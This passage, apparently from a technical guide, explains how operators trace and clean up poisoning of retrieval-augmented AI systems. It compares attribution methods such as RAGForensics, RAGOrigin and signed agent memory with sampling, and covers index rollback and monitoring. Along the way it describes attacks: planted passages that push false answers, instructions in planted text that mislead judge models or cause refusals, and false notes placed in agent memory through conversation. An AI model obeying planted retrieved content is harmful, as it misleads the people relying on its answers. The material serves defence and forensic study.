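| Versions of the index, model and prompt | Running the question again under the same conditions |
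| Answer as the user saw it | Comparing it with the new runs |

The version of each passage matters because its source may change after the system retrieves it. An attacker could alter a supplier's page on June 1 and restore the true text on June 9, and an operator who checked the page after that would find nothing wrong. For pages read live from the web, the log has to include the text itself.

### Removing passages one at a time

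The operator can start by asking the model the question without any passages. If it gives the same wrong answer, the mistake may come from its memory. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applied this check to wrong answers that had occurred without an attack and correctly identified 97% of them. But the check can mislead when a document is outdated, because the model's memory is often outdated too. If both name a former chief executive as the current one, the operator may attribute the mistake to the model and leave the document in place.

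If the model doesn't say "90 days" from memory, the next step is to rerun the question with one passage missing each time. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual score for passage i:

sᵢ = log P(answer | all passages) − log P(answer | all passages except i)

A high score means that the answer depended on that passage. Suppose the probability of "90 days" is 0.90 with all the passages:

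| Passages removed | One planted passage | Two planted passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One planted passage | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Both planted passages | – | 0.03 |

A passage's score reflects how much removing it lowers the probability of the answer. A single planted passage scores 3.4, which clearly identifies it as the cause. When there are two, each scores only about 0.01, because the one that remains is enough to produce the answer. If no removal lowers the probability at all, the method in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* attributes the whole answer to the model's memory, which would be wrong here because the answer came from the planted passages.

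One remedy is to remove similar passages together. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) does this and repeats each run several times, since a model's answers vary. Another is to compute each passage's Shapley value, which is its average effect over every order in which the passages could be added. If either of two passages is enough to produce the answer, each gets half the credit. Ten passages have 1,024 possible subsets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found that removing one passage at a time is faster but less robust when passages duplicate each other.

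This weakness matters because attackers often plant several passages. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the removal test with less computation. Zhang and colleagues tested it on attacks with five planted passages per question, and it missed 33% to 52% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 30% to 47% of the genuine ones.

### RAGForensics and RAGOrigin

Testing only the logged passages also misses planted passages that ranked just too low to be retrieved. If an attacker planted eight passages and the system retrieves five, the other three will move up once the operator deletes those five. Two methods from largely the same team therefore search further down the ranking.

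Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced RAGForensics. It needs the corpus, the question and the reported wrong answer:

1. The retriever returns the top k passages.
2. A language model judges whether each one encourages the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. The software sets aside the passages that do and retrieves again.
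4. It stops once it has found k passages that don't.

RAGForensics makes ten model calls if five planted passages fill the first list and the second list is clean. The tests covered three attacks and three question sets, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. RAGForensics wrongly flagged 0.4% to 2.7% of the genuine passages and missed up to 3.2% of the poisoned ones.

RAGOrigin, the method in *Who Taught the Lie?*, first sets how many passages to examine. It ranks the corpus by similarity to the question, divides the ranking into groups of k and has the system answer the question from each group in turn. It stops when half of the groups tried so far don't produce the wrong answer. With eight planted passages at the top and k at 5, the first two groups would probably give the wrong answer, "90 days", and the next two would not, so it would examine 20 passages.

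The software then gives each passage three scores: its similarity to the question, how well a small language model can predict the question from the passage, and how well that model can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question. It puts the scores on a common scale, averages them and splits the passages into two clusters. It labels the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Five of the attacks aimed at a chosen wrong answer, and four made the system refuse to answer:

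| Aim of the attack | Method | Genuine passages wrongly flagged | Poisoned passages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | RAGForensics | 2–6% | 0–1% |
| Wrong answer | RAGOrigin | 0–3% | 0% |
| Refusal | RAGForensics | 0–4% | 54–87% |
| Refusal | RAGOrigin | 0–3% | 0% |

RAGForensics did badly on refusals because instructions in the planted text misled the model that judged it. RAGOrigin doesn't ask a model for that judgment. It took about two seconds per report on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs, plus at most $0.0004 in model fees, and RAGForensics was similar on both. RAGOrigin typically examines a few dozen passages, so with a false-positive rate of 3% it wrongly flags less than one per report on average. That rate would be far too high for a filter on a whole corpus.

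RAGOrigin also missed almost no poisoned passages when attackers who knew the method padded them to lower their scores. But the main tests planted five passages per question, and PoisonedRAG's passages begin with the question. Kumar and Sahaym showed how much easier this makes poisoned passages to find, and two of RAGOrigin's three scores measure closeness to the question. A single well-written false update would be a harder test.

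Neither method checks whether the reported answer is wrong. Suppose Jones has replaced Smith, but somebody reports the answer "Jones" as a mistake. RAGForensics will flag the company's announcement because it supports that answer. RAGOrigin will probably flag it too, since its clustering always labels one group as poisoned. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use false reports to get genuine documents removed, and recommend that a person verify each case. The low false-positive rates above come only from reports of real attacks, so they don't measure this risk.

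Users can't report a false answer that they believe. TRACE, from *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), looks for the planted answer without a report. In the paper's tests, it detected poison better than RAGForensics and took less time. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces the suspicious phrases inside a passage, which would help when an attacker has added two sentences to a long forum thread.

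### Different causes, different responses

Tracing finds the passages that produced an answer, and a reviewer then has to determine what is wrong with them. The source register, the page's earlier versions and an official source will often settle it:

| Cause | What to do with the document | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated document | Add the date it stopped applying and keep it for questions about the past | Other documents on the same fact, and why the system missed the change |
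| Honest error | Correct or withdraw it and tell the publisher | Pages that copied the mistake |
| Poisoned document | Quarantine it | Everything from the same account or source |
| Model memory | Nothing to remove; add a current document | Related questions |
| False report | Keep it | Other reports from the same user |

The operator shouldn't mark a poisoned document as merely replaced, because the false claim would then stay in the history as if it had once been true.

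Random sampling is a poor way to review a suspect source. If an account uploaded 200 other documents and one of them is poisoned, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 50% chance of missing it. Reviewers do better to start with the documents that affect high-stakes questions and search the rest for the planted claim.

Removing poisoned passages doesn't guarantee a correct answer. After Zhang and colleagues deleted the passages that RAGForensics had found, the attacks on Natural Questions stopped working entirely, but the system answered only 52% to 56% of the affected questions correctly. Across all three question sets, the range was 40% to 84%. Accuracy rose to 96% or more when they added a short correct passage for each question, with a marker, and used the prompt to instruct the model to treat marked text as the latest information. This fix only works if somebody first supplies the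 right answer, and the operator must also strip the marker from incoming documents so that attackers can't use it to give their own text priority.

### Copies in caches, summaries and agent memory

By June 8, the 90-day claim may exist in places that a search of the corpus won't reveal. If the log records which passages went into each answer, the operator can list every answer that used the false policy, delete any cached copies and notify the customers who received those answers. The operator has to block the document first, because otherwise the next question could put the false answer back into the cache. The operator also needs to rewrite any summaries that drew on the document.

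An agent's stored memory is harder to clean. Some assistants save notes from one conversation and retrieve them in later ones, sometimes for other users. A note such as "refunds within 90 days" can remain in memory after its source document is removed, and an attacker may be able to create one just by talking to the agent.

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) proposes two defences for such memories. The first is a signing service that adds a tag to every note the agent writes. The service computes the tag from the note's text, the session, the time and a secret key, and the system ignores any note whose tag doesn't match. An attacker who breaks into the database but lacks the key therefore can't add a note that the system will accept. In tests on 15 policy questions about a fictional company, the tags cut the success rate of such attacks from 93–100% to zero.

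Tags don't stop a user who persuades the agent to save a falsehood, because the agent signs its own notes. For this case, the system retrieves 20 signed notes, draws five at random and answers from those. It does this five times, and a second model judges the answers and picks the majority verdict. If one of the 20 notes is false, it appears in a given sample with probability 5/20, or 0.25. The chance that it appears in at least three of the five samples is

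10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%

This is the guaranteed upper limit on the attack's success rate, even if the model treats the false note as true every time. The attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials. The limit rises to 40% with two false notes and 68% with three, so the operator also needs to restrict how many notes one user can create. When an attacker only talked to the agent and the agent wrote the false note itself, the defence reduced the success rate from 65% to 5%.

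The guarantee assumes that the key stays secret, that every note passes through the signing service, and that the judge recognises false answers. The last assumption is demanding because live questions, unlike the test questions, don't come with a known correct answer and a known false one. The method needs ten model calls per question, and accuracy without an attack fell from 90% to 85%.

Sampling also hinders genuine updates. If the refund policy changes and the agent has saved the new rule in only one of 20 notes, that note will appear in a majority of the samples 10.4% of the time. An operator should replace the old notes when a policy changes rather than wait for new ones to outnumber them.

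Sharma recommends changing the key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates all earlier notes unless the operator checks and signs them again. The tags also help with recovery, because the system has to store each note's session and time to check its tag, and the operator can use those records to find everything written in an attacker's session.

### Restoring an earlier index

Sometimes the operator can't list all the bad documents, for example because an intruder had access to the whole corpus for a week. The operator can then restore an earlier copy of the index, which should be clean if it was made before the intruder got in.

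The restored index also lacks every genuine update since May 31. Among pages that change every 30 days on average, about 23% will have changed in the eight days to June 8, and the system would again give the old information for those pages. Restoring the May 31 copy can also bring back deleted documents, such as one that the operator withdrew on June 3, even if the law required the operator to erase the personal data in it.

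The operator therefore has to replay the changes made since the copy:

1. Save the current index as evidence and restore the old one beside it, out of users' reach.
2. Apply all withdrawals and erasures made since the copy.
3. Add the new documents again, starting with official sources and urgent topics, and fetch them from their publishers where possible.
4. Hold anything that came through the compromised account until somebody has reviewed it.
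5. Rerun the reported questions and the usual tests, then switch users to the restored index.

When tracing has found a few bad documents from one source, deleting them is usually better than restoring the index from an older copy. The copy must predate the attack, and hoaxes like the one on Chinese Wikipedia can go unnoticed for more than a decade. Restoring also means replaying every update made since the copy. Doing that without review would bring the poison back, and reviewing all the updates could take weeks.

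### Signals to monitor

Tran and colleagues describe tracing methods as still mostly diagnostic, because they start only after something has gone wrong. Monitoring can shorten the time before anyone notices. The operator can ask a fixed set of important questions every day and compare the answers and sources with those of the day before:

| Signal | Possible attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
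| The answer to a stable question changes | False update | Real change |
| A new source supplies most passages for one question | Several planted passages | New official page, or a breaking story |
| One new passage determines the answer | Single planted passage | First report of a change |
| Refusals rise on one subject | Attack meant to block answers | Missing documents, or an overcautious filter |
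| Many users report the same answer | Poisoned document | Outdated document, or a campaign of false reports |

Every signal can have an innocent explanation, so an alarm should prompt a review, not automatically remove a document. Genuine changes will cause many of the alarms. If companies change chief executives every five years on average, an operator monitoring 1,000 companies should expect about four changes a week. Blocking each new name until someone reviews it would delay all of these updates, so the system should show both the old and new names, with their dates and sources, until the review is done.
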